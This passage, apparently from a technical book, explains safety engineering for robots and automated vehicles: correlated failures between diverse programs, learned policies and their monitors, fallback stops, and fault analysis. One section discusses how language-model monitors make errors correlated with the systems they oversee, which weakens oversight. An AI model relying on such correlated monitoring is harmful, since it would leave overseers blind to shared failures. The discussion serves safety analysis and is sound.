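The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in only about 130 cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with very high statistical confidence.

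Their counts also show how well voting would have worked. Averaged over all possible groups of three versions, at least two of the three were wrong in about 37 cases per million. That is 19 times better than a single version, but an engineer who assumed independent failures would have predicted about one case per million, underestimating the risk by a factor of more than 30.

Some of the shared failures came from different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. Several programmers, for example, mishandled geometrical special cases such as three points on a line. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this effect mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. For two programs written separately, the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

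p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Separate programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, each program fails on 10% of these, and no program fails on the others. Each program's average failure probability is 0.01, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on an input with probability 0.0001. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, ten times as high. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if the two methods had no hard inputs in common, the two programs would never fail together.

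Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues in Los Angeles, criticised the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined development process and more thorough acceptance tests would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently. In their original paper, they had advised using the method with care and including shared errors in any reliability estimate. Better development would probably have reduced the number of failures, but it would not have made every input equally difficult. The factor of 30 comes from one small problem and a group of student programmers, so it does not apply to other software.

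### A bound that does not assume independence

If engineers cannot multiply two programs' failure probabilities, they need another way to estimate how often both will fail. Littlewood and John Rushby found one in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…* (2012). Their method applies when one channel, here the backup, is simple enough that it may contain no design fault.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning a situation in which the system has to act. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, in other words that it would fail on at least one demand it could meet. The argument has three steps:

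1. If the simple channel is perfect, the two channels never fail together. A joint failure therefore requires the complex channel to fail and the simple channel to be imperfect.
2. Whether the simple channel is imperfect was settled when engineers built it. A demand on which the complex channel happens to fail does not change that, so the probability of both conditions is p_A × p_B.
3. An imperfect channel may still work on this particular demand, so the probability of a joint failure is at most p_A × p_B.

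For the cart, a demand could be an encounter with a person in the aisle. If the policy fails to slow down in one of 1,000 encounters, and the braking program has a 1% chance of having a design fault, both fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. This limit holds even if a faulty braking program would fail in exactly the same encounters as the policy.

The bound is most useful for a simple backup, because p_B is small only if engineers have good reason to believe the program has no faults. They may be able to justify a value of 0.01 for a short braking program that they have proved correct. A large program or a neural network almost certainly fails on some input, so p_B is close to 1 and the bound is barely lower than p_A. A learned fallback policy may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to show this by measuring how often it fails when the main policy fails.

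The value of p_B is a judgement, since nobody can build the same program 100 times and count the faulty ones. Littlewood and Rushby also point out that an assessor's doubts about p_A and p_B can be linked. If the specification gives the wrong stopping distance, for example, the policy's tests may be misleading and the braking program may be wrong too. Perfection refers only to design, so worn brakes and broken sensors need a separate estimate. The product also does not limit needless interventions, because a faulty backup can stop the cart while the policy is working correctly.

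### Whether learned models err together

Two neural networks trained on similar data can fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. If neither training set includes crouching workers, both networks may miss a crouching worker, even if different companies trained the networks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.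 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

These results concern text, so they do not show how often a robot's policy and its monitor fail together. They are still a reason for caution, because VLAs and the vision-language models that monitor them both start from networks trained on internet images and text. Choosing a monitor from a different company may not make its errors independent of the policy's.

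Some failure detectors depend more directly on the policy because they read its activations or its encoding of the camera image. Like a latent safety filter, they cannot react to anything the encoding leaves out.

Testers need to measure how often a monitor misses hazards in the situations where the policy fails, because the monitor's overall accuracy does not show whether the two fail together. Suppose the policy fails in 5% of situations and the monitor misses a hazard in 1%. If the errors were independent, both would fail in 0.05% of situations. If all the monitor's misses occurred where the policy also fails, both would fail in 1%, which is 20 times as often.

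The real-robot test of Sentinel with a chair allows a small check of this type between two monitors. Among ten failed runs, the consistency score missed two and the vision-language model missed one, but they never missed the same run. Engineers hope for this result from monitors that work differently. However, with so few misses, two monitors with unrelated errors would produce the same result 80% of the time, so the test cannot show whether these monitors' errors are linked.

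### Different methods for detecting obstacles

Instead of a second learned model, the backup can be a method that engineers can analyse. Perception Simplex uses such a method for self-driving cars. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer detects obstacles from the geometry of laser measurements, without recognising what they are. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer brakes the car to a stop.

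*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the laser sensor and the algorithm's settings. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find a 0.5 m obstacle within 20 m, but a 0.3 m one only within 10 m. The distance at which detection is certain limits how fast the car can travel and still stop in time. No such formula exists for a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

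The weakness of Perception Simplex is that it can brake needlessly. Its safety layer does not know where the lanes are, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex, which Sha helped to develop, lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of the lanes. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest.

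Safety standards usually prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified information, such as the output of lane detection. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if neither the borrowed function nor the function under protection depends on the other. Lane detection qualifies because it does not use the output of the learned obstacle detector. An early processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not qualify, since one fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer.

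They tested the design in simulation, with an obstacle that the learned system always missed. Each arrangement had ten runs per position of the obstacle:

| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Lane information prevented most of the needless stops, and no car hit the obstacle in the next lane. But ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof, which assumes stationary obstacles and correct sensor readings.

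The safety layer can also send the position of the missed obstacle back to the learned system so that it can plan again. In a separate simulation with a planner that accepts such information, the car completed 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane, instead of stopping in front of the obstacle.

The guarantee covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the safety layer may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake for it. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk of harm in this case from three probabilities: f₁, that the lane error causes harm by itself; f₂, that the missed obstacle does so without a safety layer; and f₃, that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The risk is f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.5,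 although Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal.

How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. Bansal and colleagues call them independent because neither uses the other's output, but that does not make their failures statistically independent. In their test system, one neural network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so a dirty lens or an unusual road could disturb both at once.

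The safety layer and the learned system it protects both use laser data. The safety layer processes the data differently, so it can detect an obstacle that the network misses, but both lose their data if the scanner stops working. To handle that failure, the car needs another type of sensor, such as radar, or a rule that it slows down and stops when laser data are missing. A scanner that sends plausible but wrong distances is harder to handle, because the error can be detected only by comparing its data with another sensor's.

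## What a robot should do when it fails

When a car's laser data are missing, stopping is usually safe in a car park, but in the fast lane of a motorway the next driver may not notice the stopped car in time. Designers therefore have to examine the response to a failure as closely as the monitor that triggers it.

### Safe states and how long they last

Whether a state is safe depends on which parts of the robot still work, who is nearby and how long the robot has to stay in that state. A drone with ten minutes of battery left can hover safely for five minutes, but not for the half hour it may take someone to repair its radio link. A robot arm with its brakes on can usually stay still for days. But if the arm has pinned a person's hand to the table, staying still prolongs the injury, so someone must be able to release the brakes by hand.

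More exactly, a condition is a safe state for a time T if the machine can reach it without causing harm and maintain it for that long with the parts that still work, and if none of the stated harms occurs during that time.

A fail-safe robot gives up its task to reach a safe state, while a fail-operational robot keeps going because stopping at once would be dangerous. In degraded operation, a robot continues with less speed, range or function. For example, a cart that has lost one of its two scanners finishes its delivery at walking pace.

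| Machine | If all power is cut | A condition it can stay in | What must work to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm bolted to the floor | Spring-applied brakes hold the joints, but the gripper may drop its load | Motionless, with nobody trapped | The brakes |
| Drone | It falls | On clear ground | Motors, balance control, a position estimate and enough battery |
| Car on a motorway | It rolls to a stop in its lane | Parked away from traffic | Steering, brakes and a view of the next lane |
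| Walking robot | It falls | Sitting or lying down, clear of people | Leg motors and balance control |

Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car at 120 km/h, takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 143 m to stop. If a bend hides the car until it is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 80 km/h.

The car should therefore keep driving after its main steering fails, but only until it reaches the hard shoulder. Suppose that takes 15 s and the backup steering fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance of the backup failing in those 15 s is about one in 2.4 million, compared with one in 10,000 if the car continued its journey for an hour. This assumes that whatever disabled the main steering has not also damaged the backup.

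### Stop categories

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power supply. The definitions come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

| Category | What the machine does | Result for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | It falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | It stays up only if it has reached a stable posture before the cut |
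| 2 | Stops under control and keeps the power on | It stands, as long as its balance control works |

Category 0 is the simplest because it needs no working software, but the machine can take longer to stop. If the warehouse cart had no spring-applied brakes and slowed only through rolling resistance, at perhaps 0.2 m/s², it would roll 10 m from its top speed of 2 m/s. Controlled braking would stop it in 1 m, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act.

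In a category 1 stop, the motors need power and a working controller until the machine stops. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed period in case the controller fails. A walking robot that needs three seconds to reach a stable posture will fall if the timer allows only two.

Under the standard, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with power removed. A robot that stands still under power has therefore not completed an emergency stop. It will fall when power is removed unless it first reaches a posture it can hold without power.

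### When cutting power makes a robot fall

Traditional industrial robots stand on a fixed base, so cutting the power rarely topples them. A large humanoid can injure someone by falling, and some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one killed or seriously injured by a humanoid.

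People near a falling humanoid robot would have little time to get clear. Digit 5, a new humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. By a rough calculation, a rigid rod of that height, already leaning by 5°, takes about 1.3 s to reach the floor, and its top end lands at about 7 m/s. A real robot's legs would probably fold, which would change the speed and direction of the fall, but the example suggests that anyone within about 1.8 m could be in danger.

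The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This would reduce the area in which it could hit someone, but the robot still needs enough working joints to control the collapse.

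Dexmate, a company in California, avoids the problem with a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. Its co-founder said the low centre of mass means the robot "will not fall". Such a robot can stop without having to balance, although a heavy load at full reach or a steep ramp could still tip it over. Because it has wheels, it cannot climb stairs.

### How Digit's stop changed

Agility's robots illustrate how a stop can introduce a new hazard. In Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company describes the changes it made as the robots moved from research into warehouses and factories:

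1. At first, the only device that provided functional safety was a remote emergency stop, which relied on a person to notice the danger.
2. Agility then added an external safety controller. If communication between this controller and the robot failed, the robot fell.
3. Later robots carried a safety PLC, an industrial computer separate from the main control system, which could step in after a software fault or a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, so that the robot could come to a controlled stop before losing power or after losing communication.
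4. Because people nearby were still not safe enough, every robot in the field worked behind physical barriers.

In the second step, the designers presumably treated a lost signal from the controller as a reason to stop. This is sensible for a cart with spring-applied brakes, but it made a robot that has to balance fall when the connection dropped. Moving the safety computer onto the robot provided a way to detect a fault and respond to it without the radio link.

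The Robot Report listed a category 1 stop among the new features of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit in spring 2025. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that, after someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The program that balances the robot must keep working during this time. The safety PLC can start a controlled stop when the task software fails, but the robot may still fall if the balance program or a leg motor has failed.

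Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) adds that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, a grade for safety controls that corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The grade applies to those functions and does not measure how often the robot falls.

There is not yet enough operating experience to confirm such a rate. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The robots also worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about how they behave near people.

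### Digit 5 avoids people, stops or sits down

Agility presented Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. The company claims that the robot detects people with sensors and AI software, then moves around them, stops or sits down. The robot signals its movements with lights and sounds. techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close.

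Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says that the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes the intended pattern, in which the robot moves aside or waits when a person is some distance away and may sit down when the person comes very close. This graded response replaces a single emergency response and interrupts less work.

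Sitting down lowers a balancing robot's body, so a fall would do less damage, and the robot can then switch off its motors if the seated posture is stable without power. But sitting takes time. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 s to react and 2 s to sit, and could hit anyone within 1.8 m if it fell on the way down. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover about 3.7 m in that time, so the robot would have to start sitting when the person was still 5.5 m away.

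Such a distance is not always available. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. The video shows that a working robot can perform the movement, but not what it would do if a knee motor failed halfway down, when the person would already be within reach.

The robot must also detect a person before it can respond to them. Agility runs person detection on an onboard Nvidia computer, so the response depends partly on a trained model, and certifying that model raises separate questions. If a stack of bins hides a person, the robot will not respond unless another sensor detects them.

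Agility is therefore also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a hand-held device for stopping a robot and systems that give it information beyond what its own sensors detect. For example, a camera above an aisle could detect the person behind the bins. The camera's warning travels over a connection that can fail, so the robot also has to respond safely when it loses the connection, which is what the onboard controlled stop is meant to do.

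These are plans and claims for a product that Agility expects to offer in early access in the first half of 2027 and make generally available by the end of that year. Bloomberg reports that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

Existing safety standards leave a gap for such robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

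ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition does not mention a human shape, so it includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on two wheels. It would not cover a humanoid on a broad, stable base.

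ISO's project page listed the document as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that ISO's member countries would then vote on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that work officially began in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and publication was planned for about May 2028. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will be on sale before the standard is published.

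The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, not homes or shops. A planned second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications. This division matters because whether a stop is safe depends on where the robot is. A robot that sits down in an open hall leaves people room to walk past, but one that sits at the top of a staircase may block the way out or fall down the stairs.

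Agility and other companies contribute to the standard. Manufacturers know best how their robots fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their products can meet. Research has not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that most of them focused on physical safety, including falls, and that current research was slow to adopt the main safety standards.

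### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, a safe state is called a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A level 3 system can rely on a person to take over when prompted, but a level 4 vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, has to reach the condition by itself.

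A stopped vehicle may still be in danger or endanger others, so the risk is "minimal" rather than zero. J3016 allows anything from stopping in the current lane to leaving traffic or returning to a depot. Moving out of the lane usually lowers the risk of another car hitting the vehicle, but more of the vehicle's systems must still work, and it must perceive its surroundings correctly. Two incidents in San Francisco show how each choice can go wrong.

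### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was seriously injured.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After such an impact, the car was programmed to pull out of traffic if it could still drive. One camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them as belonging to a person.

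Pulling over was a reasonable response to a minor side impact, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car or caught on it. This condition was unstated, and the collision with a pedestrian that triggered the fallback was the kind of event most likely to violate it. To check the condition, the car relied on perception software that could no longer locate the person it had just hit.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles. It told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its recall report that the updated vehicles would remain stationary after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would reveal such a fault, but engineers could have staged the situation with a dummy under the car.

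Remaining stationary after a collision can also be wrong, for example when the car is on a railway crossing or its battery is on fire. No single default is right for every collision, so the car has to determine enough about its situation to choose a response, and it needs a reasonable fallback for when it cannot.

Regulators also acted on how Cruise had reported the crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing safety and misrepresentation. In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports had left out the dragging. Two months later, it admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Regulators and other developers cannot correct a fallback without an accurate account of what it did.

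### Stopping to ask for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at some of the dark junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what they see. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a sudden rise in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

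For a single car, waiting a few seconds for confirmation is cautious and does little harm. But this fallback works only if an answer arrives quickly, which depends on how many other cars are asking, and that condition can fail abruptly. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cars and enough remote staff to answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute across the fleet, and no car waits long.

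During a power cut, each moving car sends the staff a request once every 15 minutes. With all 1,000 cars moving, that is 67 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 40, so a queue builds up. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are waiting and the other 600 are making 40 requests a minute. Each waiting car then stands still for about ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

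If the cars asked half as often, they would make at most 33 requests a minute, and there would be no lasting queue. A fairly small change in how often a car asks for help can therefore determine whether hundreds of cars block the streets. A test with one car would never reveal this, because its request would always get an immediate answer.

Waymo's changes fit this explanation. The company announced an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It described the confirmation checks as a precaution from an earlier stage of deployment. During the outage, it had paused its service and had its cars pull over and park before returning to their depots in groups. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but each check Waymo removes gives people one less chance to correct a car's mistake. The company's figure of 7,000 crossings does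 not show how many needed a person's approval.

AB 1777, a California law signed in 2024, addresses part of the problem. From July 2026, emergency officials can send an electronic message that marks an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. The law also requires a telephone line for emergency services and a way for them to talk to someone through the vehicle. These measures help keep cars out of a blocked district, but they help less with a car already waiting at a junction for permission to move, because an instruction to leave does not include how to cross the junction.

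### When a whole fleet falls back

Cruise's fallback injured someone because a single taxi misjudged its situation, while Waymo's caused trouble because many taxis used a fallback that would have been harmless for one. Both cases suggest that engineers, who often assume nothing more can go wrong once a fallback starts, should treat it as another behaviour that needs its own list of preconditions and its own tests, including tests with many machines at once.

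Warehouse robots could have the same problem. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own transparent enclosure. If 150 robots without enclosures sat down whenever a person came close, they would delay a few deliveries in normal work. But during a fire alarm, everyone would walk to the exits at once, and dozens of robots would sit down as designed, blocking the aisles people need to escape.

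If a group of robots shares one wireless network and each robot makes a controlled stop when it loses the signal, a single broken router stops all of them wherever they are. This common-cause failure can happen even if every safety computer works perfectly. With Agility's earlier external controller, a network failure might have made several robots fall at the same time.

Designers of a robot fleet also need a safety requirement for the fleet as a whole, for example that a clear path at least 1.2 m wide leads from every workplace to an exit. No robot can check this from its own position and sensors, because whether the path is clear depends on where the other robots are. A central program can enforce the requirement in normal operation by limiting how many robots enter each aisle. It could also send robots to marked parking bays when the fire alarm sounds, before people reach the aisles.

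The robots still need a rule for when the central program is unreachable. While connected, they could store the location of the nearest free bay, then go there if the connection is lost, provided that they can still locate themselves and nobody is in the way. Otherwise, they would have to sit down where they are. The operator can keep the escape route open even then by never letting robots into aisles that one seated robot could block, though this makes journeys longer on ordinary days.

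## Checking the monitor and the backup

The cart's monitor, decision logic and brakes can themselves fail, so engineers have to find out what the cart does when one of them fails. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each part and traces the effects of its possible failures. A fault tree starts with a harmful event and traces it back to its causes. In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose and observe the response.

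### One failure at a time

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes FMEA as a structured bottom-up analysis of the effects of each possible failure. For the cart, the analysis might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance scanner | Sends no data | The cart brakes | At once |
| Distance scanner | Reads 0.2 m too long | The cart stops 0.3 m from a person instead of 0.5 m | At the next calibration |
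| Decision logic | Always passes on the policy's command | None until the policy makes a dangerous mistake | At the next test or in an accident |
| Brakes | Reach only half their normal deceleration | The cart hits a person in an emergency | At the next test or in an accident |
| Brakes | Engage without a command | The cart stops abruptly and may lose its load | At once |

Weak brakes may go unnoticed for months if the policy normally brakes gently. Brakes that engage by themselves are easy to notice, but then the backup itself can create a hazard.

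FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that requires two failures. It also covers only failures that the analysts have thought of.

### A fault tree for the cart

A fault tree shows how failures combine. An AND gate means that an event occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the cart, the harmful event is that it comes within 0.5 m of a person while moving:

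- Harm (AND)
  - The policy gives an unsafe command: once in 100 hours
  - The protection fails (OR)
    - The monitor misses the danger: 4 in 1,000,000 cases
    - The backup fails to stop the cart: 6 in 1,000,000 cases

The OR gate adds the probabilities, giving a total of one in 100,000. The AND gate multiplies this total by the rate of unsafe commands. The result is harm once in 10 million hours, as in the earlier cart example.

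If the two failures sometimes coincide, the sum overestimates the true probability, so the addition is conservative even without independence. The multiplication is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the policy has made a mistake than at other times.

Common-cause failures, such as dust on a shared sensor, violate the assumption that failures are independent, so engineers give them a separate branch of the fault tree, directly below the harmful event. If these failures cause harm once in a million hours, the total rate of harm from all branches is about once in 900,000 hours, and better brakes would hardly reduce it.

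### Faults that stay hidden

The probability of a failed backup also depends on how often someone tests it. Suppose faults disable the brakes at a rate of λ per hour and come to light only in a test every T hours. On average, a fault occurs halfway between two tests and stays hidden for T/2 hours. The backup is therefore unavailable for a share of about λT/2 of the time, as long as λT is small. For a rate of 0.0001 per hour, or one fault in 10,000 hours, this gives:

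| Time between tests | Share of time without a working backup |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5% |
| 100 hours | 0.5% |
| 10 hours | 0.05% |
| 7 minutes | 0.0006% |

The fault tree assumed that the backup fails in 6 of 1,000,000 cases, which would require testing the backup every seven minutes. With a test every ten hours, harm would occur about once in 200,000 hours instead of once in 10 million.

The policy needs to be stopped about once every 100 hours, so with 1,000 hours between tests, a real emergency would usually come before the next test. The cart's failure to stop would then reveal the fault.

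The cart can test its brakes often without losing much time. At every loading bay, it could stop using the backup's brake command and measure its deceleration. It could also test its scanner against a fixed post at a known distance.

Such quick tests do not find every fault. Suppose they detect 90% of faults, and only a full inspection every 10,000 hours finds the rest, such as brakes that slip only under a full load. These remaining faults occur at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, so they alone leave the cart without a working backup about 5% of the time, no matter how often the quick test runs.

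Repairs can introduce hidden faults too. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 with a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the shop did not detect the error. The investigators also could not establish that anyone had performed the installation test properly. The sensor's manufacturer has since added an independent final check to its repair manual.

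### How needless interventions brought down two aircraft

The faulty sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program in the 737 MAX's flight computers, used this measurement. When the reading was too high in manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS resembled a backup controller for an untrusted policy in that it acted on a sensor reading without a command from the pilots.

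The NTSB's account, based on the preliminary accident reports, shows how MCAS acted when there was no need:

1. The left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.
2. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.
3. The pilots countered this with switches that move the stabilizer. Using the switches reset MCAS, and because the reading was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.
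4. After a pause while the flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements.

All 189 people on board Lion Air flight 610 died. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the final Indonesian report, which lists reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. In March 2019, a sensor error of about 59° activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

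Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it was not needed. It classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it promptly.

The changes the FAA required to MCAS are relevant to other automatic interventions. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor should not activate it. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

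The warning that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed was also faulty. Boeing had intended it for every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

A second sensor can reduce either missed dangers or needless interventions, but a simple voting rule cannot reduce both. Suppose each of two scanners misses a person in one of 1,000 cases, reports a person who is not there equally often, and fails independently of the other:

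| The cart brakes if | Missed person | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either scanner reports a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Both scanners report a person | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The cart should brake if either scanner reports a person, because stopping is usually safe. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about lifts. The doors must not close on someone, but people can take the stairs if a false alarm stops the lift. They list situations in which the F-16's ground collision avoidance system must not start a recovery, such as landing or refuelling in the air. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery.

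Unnecessary braking still needs its own branch in the fault tree. Suppose the cart brakes unnecessarily once every 50 hours, and in one of every 10,000 such stops a forklift hits the cart and the forklift driver is injured. That is one injury per 500,000 hours, 20 times the rate calculated for the protection failing to stop the cart.

### Injecting faults

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation. According to the NTSB, it moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the accident flights, the same sensor error also triggered alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column. The crews therefore faced a more confusing situation than the pilots in the simulator.

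Testers should therefore inject a fault at its source and let all its effects follow. For the cart, the tests could include these:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Unplug the scanner | The cart brakes |
| Make the scanner repeat its last reading | The monitor detects that the distance is not changing as it should, and the cart brakes |
| Crash the policy's program | The backup stops the cart |
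| Delay the monitor's signal to the brakes by 0.1 s | The brakes detect the late signal and engage by themselves |

When the cart approaches a standing person at 2 m/s, the measured distance should fall by 0.2 m each control cycle, so a constant reading suggests that the scanner has frozen. Hobbs and colleagues recommend both plausibility checks like this one and checks for missing signals. The delayed-signal test needs a dummy because an undetected delay of 0.1 s would leave only 0.3 m between the cart and the dummy.

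The result can also depend on when a failure occurs. A scanner that fails while the cart is standing still does no harm, but the same failure just after the monitor switches control to the backup may expose a programming fault. Testers can run thousands of combinations of failure and timing in simulation and repeat the most dangerous ones with the real cart.

Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but not how often that fault occurs. Those rates have to come from maintenance records or tests of individual parts.

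### Separating the guard from the policy

If the policy and its guard (the monitor, decision logic and backup) share a computer, a fault in the policy can disable the guard. Each shared resource creates a different risk:

- Processor: a policy that suddenly needs more computing time can delay the monitor.
- Power supply: a voltage drop can switch off both programs.
- Clock: if a shared clock runs at half speed, the monitor checks the distance every 0.2 s instead of every 0.1 s, but its own timers still show 0.1 s. At 2 m/s, the cart can travel an extra 0.2 m before the monitor reacts.
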